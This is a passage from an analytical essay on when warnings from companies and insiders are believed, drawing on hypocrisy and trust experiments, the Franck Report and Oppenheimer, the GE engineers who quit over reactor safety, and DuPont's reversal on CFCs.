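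The third experiment by Yoon and colleagues directly varied how much a company gave to charity and how much it spent advertising its gifts. It used the hardest conditions from the first experiment, in which a cigarette maker supports cancer charities and advertises the fact. Some of the 139 students learned that the company gave $18.3 million and spent $2.1 million on the advertising, while others learned the reverse. The company's rating was 3.27 among students who heard nothing about gifts, 4.17 when most of the money went to the charities, and 1.63 when most went to advertising. A large donation thus improved students' opinion of a tobacco company even though the company advertised it.

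The students received tables ranking companies by how much they gave and by how much they spent on advertising. Real audiences rarely see such clear figures. The ratings measured how much people liked the company, not whether they would believe what it said about cancer.

### When a company's conduct contradicts its words

In *Corporate Hypocrisy*, the marketing researchers Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) varied whether people first learned of a firm's statement about its social responsibility or of conduct that contradicted it. The firm looked more hypocritical when the statement came first. They also found that a company could reduce the damage by "inoculation", exposing people in advance to a weak form of the criticism.

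When a company's statements and conduct conflict, the conflict is more damaging if the statement came first. The order is therefore worse for a firm that promised from its founding to put safety first and later released something risky than for one that sold a product for decades and then warned about it. The firm that broke its promise may even look more hypocritical than a firm that never promised anything, even if it behaves better.

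Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, later distinguished between impressions of hypocrisy that come from deception and those that come from inconsistency, which needs no intent to mislead. *Corporate social irresponsibility and corporate hypocrisy* adds that people can tell hypocrisy from a failure to meet a standard for lack of ability or resources by inferring whether the firm's motive is genuine. A company that says it cannot stop selling unless its rivals do too, because they would take over the market, is claiming that kind of inability. People who already think its concern is genuine may accept the excuse, but others will probably see it as another reason to distrust the company.

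Hypocrisy seems to reduce firms' sales outside the laboratory too. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) combines two experiments with ten years of data on 3,308 firms, and reports that consumers buy less from companies that falsely claim responsible practices. These sales data cannot fully separate the effect of hypocrisy from the effect of the bad conduct itself, and customers who stop buying from a company may still believe what it says about risk.

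### Whether it helps to admit the commercial motive

If people punish companies for hiding an obvious motive, admitting it should help. Terwel draws this conclusion from the companies that gave both a public-interest reason and a self-interested one. He applies it to the Brent Spar, an oil storage structure that Shell wanted to sink at sea in 1995. Shell said the environmental risks were negligible, the campaign group Greenpeace replied that sinking was simply the cheap option, and public opposition forced Shell to abandon the plan. Terwel argues that people would have been more likely to accept Shell's position if the company had admitted that sinking the structure would save money.

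His experiments do not quite test this. The economic reason he describes for the 78 students was that storage would benefit the Dutch economy. People expect companies to say such things, but a company that gives this reason hasn't admitted anything about its own profits. A fairer test would compare a company that says "We will make money from this, and we also think it is right" with companies that say only one half of that.

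Studies of companies that disclose their own bad news come closer to testing a real admission. The idea comes partly from the courtroom, where lawyers "steal thunder" by revealing damaging evidence about their own client before the other side can. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), in *Stealing thunder*, tested it on a company in a crisis. People found the company more credible when it disclosed the problem itself than when someone else disclosed it first. Those who found the company more credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe.

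That second result is a concern for anyone who hopes a company's confession will make the public take a danger seriously. Stealing thunder is a way to limit the damage from bad news. A company that admits a fault in its product may gain trust and leave people less alarmed. This helps a firm protect its sales but defeats the purpose of a sincere warning.

Companies do not always benefit from disclosing their own bad news. *Softening the blow* (2014) reports that doing so considerably reduced the impact of the news for some companies by making them seem more trustworthy, but made no difference for companies with a good reputation. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), self-disclosure worked when people were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. The motivated-reversal critique makes people aware of this, so it may reduce the benefit even when critics prove nothing about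 the company's motives. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of Western and non-Western cases and concluded that the strategy may not work equally well across cultures.

However, Fuoli and colleagues found that an accused company restored more of its perceived integrity and benevolence by denying the accusation than by apologizing, even when the evidence against it was strong. A denial leaves some doubt about the company's guilt, which an apology removes. But they describe this as a short-term effect, and a company that denies a danger may have to explain its denial when more evidence comes out. The company in their study was also responding to an accusation, whereas a company that steals thunder discloses a problem before anyone has accused it.

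#### Hypocrites who admit it

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, offer a reason why admission might work. They argue that people dislike hypocrites less for their inconsistency than for falsely implying, by condemning a misdeed, that they don't commit it themselves. Participants judged hypocrites even more harshly than people who falsely said outright that they behaved well. But they did not negatively judge hypocrites who admitted to doing what they condemned. Admitting to an unrelated misdeed did not help.

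These were judgments of individuals, and companies may get less sympathy. Under the theory, though, a firm that openly sells what it warns about sends no false signal about whether it makes the product. Its warning may still imply other things, such as that the firm takes more care than its rivals or would stop if the danger became too great. If those are false, admitting that it sells the product is like confessing to the unrelated misdeed, because the admission doesn't correct what the audience gets wrong.

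### How easily trust is lost

One good act may do little to restore the public's trust in a company that has lost it. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, argued that trust usually grows slowly but that a single mishap or mistake can destroy it. He asked 103 students to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly each of 45 imagined news events about a nuclear power plant in their community would raise or lower their trust in its management. Events that lowered trust generally had much more impact than events that raised it.

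People may be rational to react this way. Yoon and colleagues note that bad behavior is usually more informative than good behavior, because social pressure pushes everyone to behave well and even bad people sometimes do. A year without an accident is nearly as likely under careless managers as under careful ones, so it should change opinions little. A falsified inspection record is much more likely under dishonest managers than honest ones, so it should change opinions a lot. It is also a bigger event than a quiet year. Slovic's comparison therefore shows that typical bad news outweighs typical good news, but not that bad news would still outweigh good news if the two were equally informative.

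Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, later surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that bad news again had more impact than good news overall. But people with clear views for or against the food tended to interpret events in line with those views, and bad news outweighed good news mainly among people whose views fell in between. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, found that the imbalance also varied with how dangerous the industry seemed and how specific the news was. Nuclear power may have been an especially favorable case for Slovic's claim, because people fear the industry and can easily picture a specific failure.

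In the experiments on good works, the size of a company's losses and gains depended heavily on the events that researchers chose. The cigarette maker's rating fell by 1.64 points when it spent mostly on advertising, but rose by only 0.90 when it spent mostly on the charities. Exxon's rating fell by 1.21 points in the most damaging version and rose by 1.89 in the most helpful one. These ratings measure liking rather than trust, but they don't suggest that companies always lose more than they can gain.

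Slovic did find one good event that strongly increased trust, the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down if they thought it unsafe. Such a board is a credible signal, because managers who expected to hide problems would not want to give outsiders that power. It also addresses the fear that a company will change its mind, since later managers could not simply ignore the board.

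## Nuclear scientists and engineers who turned against their own work

Two well-documented groups of insiders turned from building nuclear technology to warning the public about it. In 1945 physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb began campaigning for its control. In 1976 three engineers quit General Electric (GE) to campaign against nuclear reactors. The evidence of how people received them is mostly indirect: a law, a ballot and a list of later clients.

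### The physicists who built the bomb

The Manhattan Project was the secret U.S. wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Its Metallurgical Laboratory, at the University of Chicago, had to prove that a nuclear chain reaction would work and that reactors could make plutonium. The main effort then moved elsewhere. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that this gave the Chicago scientists more time and distance for second thoughts than their colleagues at other sites had.

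In June 1945 seven scientists working on the atomic bomb project sent the US government a secret report, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They asked the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning, and to demonstrate it first in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust that nations needed to agree on international control, and that without such control an arms race would follow. They expected secrecy to protect the American lead for a few years at most.

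In the preamble to *The Franck Report*, the scientists were careful about what their work qualified them to say. They wrote that they "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, and claimed only to be among the few people who knew about a grave danger.

A panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the opposite advice a few days later. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Oppenheimer and their colleagues saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel, too, disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems. Anyone inclined to trust the scientists who built the bomb therefore had to choose which of them to believe. All of them knew what the weapon could do, but they disagreed about how Japan and the Soviet Union would react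 to it, which their work on the bomb had not taught them.

#### What the scientists won

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public. In late 1945 they started a magazine, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which lobbied Congress. They already had a role of sorts in the government's official account of the project, written by the physicist Henry Smyth. In his closing chapter, *General Summary*, Smyth called the future of the bomb a political and social question for the people to decide, with scientists helping their fellow citizens understand it.

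Their first fight was over who would run atomic energy at home. The War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers hold the leading posts and imposed harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy. The Federation campaigned against it, and Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian commission. This outcome is the best sign that the scientists had credibility in Washington, but it is indirect, because President Truman and many members of Congress had their own reasons for keeping the army out. Oppenheimer and two other famous members of the panel, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, had at first supported the War Department's bill, so both sides could again claim the prestige of having built the bomb. The scientists also won less than they wanted, because the Act kept strict secrecy rules.

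The scientists failed to get international control of atomic energy. The United States presented a plan to the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept inspections and penalties while the Americans still had bombs, and the talks ended without an agreement.

When the scientists began to campaign, their position was also far from American public opinion. Gallup found in the late summer of 1945 that roughly seven in ten Americans wanted the United States to keep the secret of the bomb, and only about one in seven wanted to hand control to the United Nations. In a Roper poll for Fortune magazine later that year, 54% approved of bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the government had done, and another 23% would have used many more bombs before Japan could surrender. Only 14% would have begun with a demonstration in an unpopulated place, and about 5% would not have used the bomb.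 These answers were not a rejection of the Franck Report, which was still secret.

The Chicago scientists were right on the technical question of how long secrecy would work. They had said only a few years, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies, about four years after the scientists made their prediction. By then the chance of international control had gone.

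### Rotblat, who left, and Oppenheimer, who stayed

The Chicago scientists gave up little by speaking out, since most kept their careers and many gained fame. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, gave up much more. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he left when he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned the attempt. American security officers suspected him of spying, and the authorities asked him not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

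What he gave up by leaving could not show the public his sincerity at the time, because almost nobody knew why he had left. He gave his fullest public account in 1985, relying largely on his own memory of events forty years earlier. After leaving, he moved into medical physics. In the 1950s he used Japanese measurements of fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test to work out that the weapon was far dirtier than the public had heard. He then helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. By then the story of his resignation surely added to his moral standing, but he had built his reputation on decades of other work.

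Oppenheimer stayed on as an adviser, which gave him influence but left him dependent on the government's trust. In 1949 he chaired a committee that advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance in 1953 and held a hearing in the spring of 1954. Most of the charges concerned his links with Communists before and during the war, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and slowed its development.

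The government's lawyer pressed Oppenheimer on why he had moral doubts about the hydrogen bomb after building the atomic one. Oppenheimer replied that his doubts grew when he saw that "we would tend to use any weapon we had". A majority of the hearing board found him loyal but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission then voted four to one against him, although the majority cited his character and associations and said they had not relied on his weapons advice. In 2022 the U.S. Energy Secretary voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

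A bomb-builder who argues against a bomb has the advantage of surprise, but listeners may attribute his position to a hidden motive rather than the facts. In 1954, at the height of the Cold War, Oppenheimer's opponents could find such a motive in his old political friendships. They could then treat his advice against the hydrogen bomb as further evidence of disloyalty, and the more it departed from what they expected of a patriotic weapons scientist, the more disloyal it looked.

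Neither man's experience is strong evidence about the general public, since the people who judged Oppenheimer were officials who could read secret files. Many physicists continued to trust him, but he lost the access that had let him warn the government privately.

### Three engineers leave General Electric

On February 2, 1976, three middle managers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned from GE's nuclear division in San Jose, California. According to Time magazine, Minor had been responsible for designing many safety and control systems, Hubbard had designed control rooms, and Bridenbaugh had led an industry group that reviewed devices for containing radiation.

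They stopped building reactors the same day and volunteered for the campaign for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear power. Minor (1976) wrote in his resignation letter that reactors and nuclear weapons were "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet". He said that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage, that nuclear waste would threaten thousands of generations, and that a uranium shortage would force the world to rely on plutonium. He also accused the industry of confusing the public about Proposition 15.

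The engineers took a financial risk. Minor's son told the magazine Guernica that his father had three children to support, could not expect another job in the industry and was prepared to become an electrician. Nuclear expertise turned out to be in demand elsewhere, and the three made a living from it for two decades. But their sincerity depends on what they expected in February 1976, and nobody has produced evidence that they had clients waiting.

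#### The Creative Initiative connection

Critics found another motive in the three engineers' membership in the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian movement that tried to improve human relationships and instill a reverence for life. Time reported that some scientists thought the timing of the resignations might be political, and that Bridenbaugh admitted the group's classes and discussions might have "sensitized" him and the others to nuclear hazards. Time's *The San Jose Three* added that the engineers had decided in December to leave, then worked with James Burch, a fellow member and president of a group campaigning for Proposition 15, to stage the announcement for maximum effect.

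According to Time, nobody doubted that the men were sincere, so the main accusation was that the movement had biased their understanding. The careful staging of their resignations does little to support that accusation, because people who honestly believed that reactors were dangerous and knew that a vote was coming would also have resigned when it would count.

The word "sensitized" is harder to assess. A movement that encourages its members to revere life could make them see danger where there is none, but could also give them the courage to report danger they had already noticed. The attack didn't show which effect was larger.

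The connection did weaken the warning in one way that critics seem to have missed. The three engineers had discussed nuclear hazards in the same movement and resigned on the same day, so they were not independent witnesses, and listeners should count them as little more than one. Robert Pollard, who testified beside them, had resigned separately from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

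GE replied that hundreds of people in the industry were convinced engineers could design safe reactors. This was weak evidence too, since people who work in an industry usually say its products are safe. GE also denied that the three had raised broad concerns with management, while the engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts. Committee to Bridge the Gap's *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Bridenbaugh by an antinuclear group that worked with him, says he tried to get GE, the NRC and reactor owners to act before he quit. The two accounts may be compatible, because an engineer can complain about one containment design without criticizing nuclear power in general.

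### Which of the engineers' claims held up

On February 18, 1976, the four engineers testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, Nader previewed the hearing as a confrontation between them and the committee's chairman, whom he called the leading booster of atomic power. The NRC responded to the engineers' claims by asking its independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whether any were new or called for regulatory action. The panel split the claims among five working groups and asked the NRC's staff and GE to answer them.

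GE's representative told one of these groups that the engineers had "not come up with a single new issue", according to the transcript in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Working Group No. 4* (1976). But Moeller (1976), the committee's chairman, told Congress in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* that most of the issues were familiar but six had not previously come before the committee. The NRC's staff had already considered and dismissed four of the six.

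Time had also complained that the engineers offered no new arguments. Novelty matters to a regulator deciding whether to open a new case, but much less to a voter, who may never have heard of a problem that experts have discussed for years. The news for the public was that people who designed the equipment thought these known problems were serious enough to quit over.

#### The containment

Bridenbaugh's best-known claim was about the Mark I, a containment used with many GE reactors. A containment is the structure meant to hold in radioactive material if the cooling system breaks. In the Mark I, escaping steam bubbles through a pool of water and condenses, which keeps the pressure down and allows the structure to be smaller. Bridenbaugh told ABC News (*Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest*, 2011) that the designers had not allowed for the sudden forces from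 a rapid release of steam, and that these could tear the structure apart.

GE's own evidence showed that the problem was real. In March 1976, the company told the advisory panel that more sophisticated tests for a newer design had revealed loads that called for a review of the older containments. Owners of Mark I plants were already adjusting containment pressure to increase the safety margin. GE and Bridenbaugh disagreed over whether the reactors could safely keep running in the meantime.

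Others with no known link to his movement shared his doubts. Hanauer, a senior official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, recommended in an internal memo (Hanauer, 1972) that the agency discourage this whole family of containments and eventually stop approving new ones. The Center for Public Integrity reports that his colleague Joseph Hendrie found the idea attractive but feared that a ban would cause "more turmoil than I can stand". It also describes a 1975 study for GE that concluded Mark I containments would probably need redesign and retrofitting. These assessments are much better evidence against the charge of ideological panic than the engineers' sacrifice. Hanauer reached a similar conclusion four years before the engineers did, though he gave up nothing and kept his criticism inside the government.

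GE later strengthened the steel structures and added devices to reduce the loads. Bridenbaugh said in 2011 that he believed these retrofits had dealt with the flaws that made him resign, though he still thought the Mark I was somewhat more likely than other designs to lose containment.

He was speaking a few days after a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where five of the six reactors had Mark I containments. Time's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* gave the engineers too much credit for foreseeing the disaster. They had warned about violent forces in the first moments after a pipe break, but at Fukushima the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling, the fuel melted, and heat and pressure built up over hours and days.

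The accident did support a broader worry about the design. The Center for Public Integrity reports that in 1986 Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, put the chance of a Mark I containment failing in an accident at around 90%. GE's *Mark I Containment Facts and The New York Times* (2011) stressed that the hydrogen explosions had happened in the outer reactor building, which was never meant to hold pressure. This defense was incomplete, because the hydrogen came from the damaged reactors and must have escaped from the inner containment first.

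#### Sprays, control rods and training

The engineers also said that GE had tested its emergency core sprays, which pour water over overheated fuel, only under cold conditions. They argued that steam might keep the water from reaching the fuel, and cited tests in Europe. GE admitted it measured the distribution of the spray in cold air, but said it also ran separate tests with steam and heat. A Swedish manufacturer's results had prompted it to investigate, and it had found that steam noticeably narrowed the spray from some nozzles but hardly affected others. It argued that the sprays overlapped enough to compensate. The NRC's staff saw no significant safety concern, although GE was still studying some very early reactors. The engineers were therefore right that steam could affect the spray, but they probably exaggerated the consequences.

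A GE manager described another of their concerns, an accident in which a control rod drops out of the reactor core, as already insignificant. Three weeks later, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1976) listed that accident among several issues it considered unresolved. The NRC's staff considered them resolved, but the staff's solutions lacked the documentation and approval the committee required. GE and the NRC's staff were thus more confident than the independent experts, though that doesn't prove the engineers right.

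The engineers especially stressed human error. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle had set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, disabling several safety systems. Minor told Time that the fire shook him because he had believed the designers had "built in overkill". The NRC later required plants to separate or protect the cables of backup systems.

The issues that the NRC's staff had dismissed included a need to update the simulators used to train operators. The advisory panel also said that it had never specifically considered whether fully standardized control rooms would reduce human error. Three years later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania misread what was happening in their reactor and shut down cooling that it needed, and part of the core melted. A presidential commission found serious faults in the operators' training and in the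 design of the control room. The engineers had drawn attention to this kind of weakness, though they had not predicted the accident itself.

The engineers had a good record on specific equipment, which they knew best, but their largest claims held up less well. The plutonium economy that Minor feared never arrived. The advisory panel concluded in 1976 that Americans could have confidence in the NRC's safety reviews, though it agreed that reactors should become safer. Calling reactors "not safe" is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and experience in designing control rooms gives nobody special authority to make it.

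### The vote on Proposition 15

Proposition 15 would have required existing reactors to cut their output to 60% unless Congress or the operators removed a federal limit on compensation for accidents. It would have required further cuts and banned new plants unless two-thirds of California's legislature also found that safety systems worked and that waste could be stored safely. Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) calculates that the measure, if fully applied, could have ended nuclear power in the state by 1987. Californians rejected the measure by two to one on June 8, 1976.

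Although Minor had written that an informed public would decide against nuclear power, the result is a poor measure of his and his colleagues' credibility. Voters could have believed everything the engineers said about containments and still voted no for other reasons. Opponents of the measure had $7 million to spend, and supporters had $1 million. GAO's *Federal Attempts to Influence the Outcome* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors, found that a federal energy agency had significantly increased its publicity before the vote. A week before the election, the legislature passed three milder bills, which may have persuaded undecided voters that they didn't need the initiative. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric concluded in *California's Proposition 15* that voters had found the measure too drastic and that the campaign for it was poorly managed.

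In February, Time had cited a poll in which the public favored nuclear power by more than three to one. The later two-to-one vote does not show that the engineers narrowed the gap, because the two questions were different and much else happened in between.

Hensler and Hensler (1979), in *Evaluating nuclear power*, surveyed more than 1,000 adults about the initiative. Most knew very little about nuclear plants, and how much they knew was barely related to whether they supported or opposed them. Their attitudes were most closely tied to whether they believed radioactive waste would harm future generations. Minor raised waste in his letter, but the engineers' expertise was in controls and containments, so they had the most authority on questions that probably decided few votes.

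#### What the campaign left behind

The three bills barred new nuclear plants until a federal agency had identified a way to dispose of the most radioactive waste, but exempted existing plants. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this restriction in 1983, and it remains in force. The Committee to Bridge the Gap credits Proposition 15 with producing the law. The legislature passed the bills before voters rejected the initiative, but the threat of a stricter measure may well have helped the bills pass. The engineers' campaign may therefore have contributed to a lasting policy even though it lost the vote.

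In 1977 the three founded a consulting firm, MHB Technical Associates. According to Minor's 1999 obituary in the *Los Angeles Times*, he evaluated nuclear plants for the U.S. Department of Energy, the NRC, Congress's auditors and several states. Sweden's government energy commission hired the firm to study the risks at the country's Barsebäck plant. MHB also advised the makers of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident. The film opened twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island.

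Officials would probably not have hired the engineers if they had thought them cranks, so the hiring is better evidence of credibility among specialists than the referendum is of credibility among the public. This evidence is also limited, because an agency may hire a known critic to make a review look balanced. And once MHB's income depended on clients who worried about reactors, the partners had a commercial reason to keep finding faults. That motive cannot explain why they resigned, but it is relevant to what they said afterwards.

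### Environmentalists who came to favor nuclear power

Some people have changed sides in the other direction. Stewart Brand, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a handbook of the 1960s counterculture, argued for nuclear power in his 2009 book *Whole Earth Discipline*, mainly because of climate change. Patrick Moore, an early leader of the environmental group Greenpeace, had once associated nuclear energy with nuclear war. In 2006 he became co-chair of the Clean and Safe Energy Coalition, which the American nuclear industry's trade association funded and which paid him as a consultant. (Mark Lynas, the convert in the experiment on GM crops, came to support nuclear power too.)

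Neither Brand nor Moore had designed reactors, and unlike the GE engineers, they could not report anything from inside the industry. They could show only that some people who had shared the usual environmentalist objections no longer found them convincing. That is of some interest to other environmentalists, but it is weak evidence about whether a containment will hold.

Antinuclear critics did not treat every convert to nuclear power as a paid spokesman. They made the funding central to their case against Moore. Diane Farsetta of the Center for Media and Democracy, a group that tracks public relations campaigns, counted news items that mentioned him in connection with nuclear power and found that only about one in eight disclosed his financial tie to the industry. Brand had no comparable paid role, and the energy analyst Amory Lovins, one of his most prominent critics, mostly disputed his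 claims about the cost of reactors, the land they need and the reliability of wind and solar power.

Opponents and supporters of nuclear power have both described converts to their own side without mentioning where their income came from. The Committee to Bridge the Gap's obituary describes the careers that the GE engineers gave up and the uncertainty their families faced, but leaves out the firm that supported them afterwards. Supporters of nuclear power emphasized the engineers' ties to a spiritual movement in 1976, but thirty years later many introduced Moore as a founder of Greenpeace without saying who paid him. Nobody has systematically compared the coverage of both groups, so these examples can only suggest that people look harder at the motives of converts who leave their side than of those who join it.

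Judged by the same standard, MHB's studies are still stronger evidence than Moore's statements. MHB sold studies to clients that included nuclear regulators, some of whom would have been happy with reassuring results. Moore's coalition existed to promote nuclear power and would have had no reason to keep him if he had changed his mind again. He would have made the same statements as its co-chair whether or not reactors were safe, so they are weak evidence.

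However, the payments don't explain his original conversion well, because he had already spoken in favor of nuclear power before Congress in 2005, a year before the coalition began. But he had worked for the timber industry in the 1990s, so a critic could reply that he hoped for such contracts when he spoke. That criticism applies less to the GE engineers, who had no history of paid advocacy and left secure jobs before they had a firm.

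## DuPont's reversal on CFCs, and an engineer who turned against DuPont

Unlike the GE engineers, the American chemical company DuPont may have expected to profit from changing its position. It defended chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for more than a decade, then announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them. In 2005, Glenn Evers, a former DuPont engineer, accused the company of concealing what it knew about a different group of chemicals.

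CFCs are gases that contain carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They aren't flammable or poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. They are also stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine isn't used up when it reacts with ozone, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this theory in 1974.

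### From a pledge to a phase-out

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces DuPont's position over the following years. In the mid-1970s the company had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

| Period | Scientific news | Regulation in prospect | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | A new theory, still largely untested | Bans on CFCs in spray cans | Pledged to stop if the evidence required it, and campaigned for delay |
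| Early 1980s | Forecasts of ozone loss fall from about 16% to 2–4% | Little, under President Reagan | Withdrew funding for research on substitutes |
| 1985–86 | British scientists discover the Antarctic ozone hole | Strict American limits | Backed worldwide limits |
| March 1988 | Ozone has already fallen over the Northern Hemisphere | A faster phase-out | Announced that it would stop production |

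DuPont pledged in a June 1975 *New York Times* advertisement to stop producing CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone, according to Greenpeace's *Du Pont* (1997). The wording left DuPont to decide which evidence was reputable. Greenpeace also quotes a trade magazine from the following month, in which DuPont's chairman called the ozone depletion theory "utter nonsense".

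DuPont meanwhile asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research, and warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs. The United States nonetheless banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, reports that the lobby used small businesses from across the country to pressure members of Congress.

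In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international agreement to limit CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate danger, but argued that limiting emissions was prudent because scientists might need decades to determine a safe rate of growth. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century.

Three senators then asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, writing that the evidence did not show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists reviewing the measurements, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3%. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would end production, but it set no firm timetable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, a spokeswoman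 expected the company to phase out most CFCs by the end of the century if it could develop nontoxic substitutes.

### Whether science or money moved the company

Heckert maintained that DuPont decided to phase out CFCs because of the science. He told Bohning in an interview (*Richard E. Heckert*, 1994) that the company acted three days after it received the definitive study. The published dates are nine days apart, which is still fast for a company of DuPont's size. Mac McFarland, a DuPont scientist, had sat on the panel that produced the study, and he and a colleague recommended the phase-out as soon as the report was public. Another DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

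The decision also carried a commercial risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year. DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so its sales were probably around $700 million. Its main substitutes were at least five years away, and one promising replacement for a cleaning solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Foreign competitors might have overtaken DuPont.

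Maxwell and Briscoe nevertheless make a strong case that DuPont expected to gain. The ban on spray cans had left American producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. By the 1980s the two main CFCs were only marginally profitable. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill or the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to make them. But customers would not pay such prices while they could still buy CFCs, so only governments could create the market. According to Linden, DuPont had spent $15 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, then all but stopped once it expected no further regulation. The head of its CFC division said regulation would bring "a tremendous market potential".

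The claim that nobody mentioned money during one week in March 1988 is weak evidence even if true, because DuPont had worked out the commercial case by 1986 and nobody needed to repeat it.

The timing doesn't settle the question either. As the table shows, DuPont changed course when the science changed, but the prospect of regulation changed at about the same time. A company that cared only about evidence could have made the same decisions as one that cared only about regulation. What DuPont said when the facts threatened its business is more informative.

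DuPont scientists later acknowledged that researchers had largely established in the 1970s that CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere. Linden reports that one of the DuPont scientists still argued in print in 1982 that the chemicals were short-lived. DuPont also told scientists that the CFC market was "mature", which made the future danger look smaller, but production was growing by roughly 7% a year. The company said it was not aware of this growth until 1986. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had believed DuPont's assurances, told Linden that they were lies.

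The pattern continued after the reversal. The Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site citing a congressional report, says DuPont testified in January 1990 that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". In October 1991, the company adopted 1996 as its own deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). New findings about ozone and progress on substitutes may explain some of the change. But all of these errors favored slower regulation, and honest mistakes would be unlikely to do so this consistently. The most likely explanation is that science made strict limits hard to avoid, and the prospect of selling substitutes made DuPont willing to accept them.

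### Whether a profitable reversal is worth less

DuPont's motive had no bearing on whether CFCs destroy ozone, and the evidence did not depend on the company changing its mind. Besides the panel's measurements, research aircraft had found chlorine monoxide in the air over Antarctica in 1987, as the theory predicts if chlorine is destroying ozone there.

DuPont's support for limits was weak evidence of danger to the ozone layer, because a company that expects to profit from limits might support them even if the danger is small. This mattered less by March 1988, since anyone who doubted DuPont could read the panel's report instead.

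DuPont's word was more valuable on whether the world could manage without CFCs because, as the largest producer, it knew more about substitutes than any regulator did. It had often said they were impractical. When it promised to stop making CFCs, it told customers to prepare for substitutes that it would then have to deliver. The head of the EPA called the announcement an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. Maxwell and Briscoe consider the industry's position critical to the 1990 agreement to end all CFC production by 2000.

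Profit can also make a convert more dependable. A company that gives up money out of conscience may change its mind under a new chief executive, but one that has built factories for the substitute has a continuing reason to want the old product banned. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend that regulators look for such alliances between "the green and the greedy". However, such a company will probably support regulation only as far as it profits from it.

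The delay is a better reason to criticize DuPont than the profit. Linden reports that the world produced nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988. DuPont made only part of that, and Heckert was right that one company could not have solved the problem alone. But DuPont used its influence to oppose limits for most of those years.

### How others treated DuPont's word afterwards

No survey seems to have measured trust in DuPont before and after the announcement, so the evidence is indirect. The EPA gave the company an award for protecting the ozone layer in 1990, and its relations with Congress improved. But Congress did not defer to DuPont, and that same year it taxed CFCs to capture some of the extra profit that producers would make as the chemicals became scarce.

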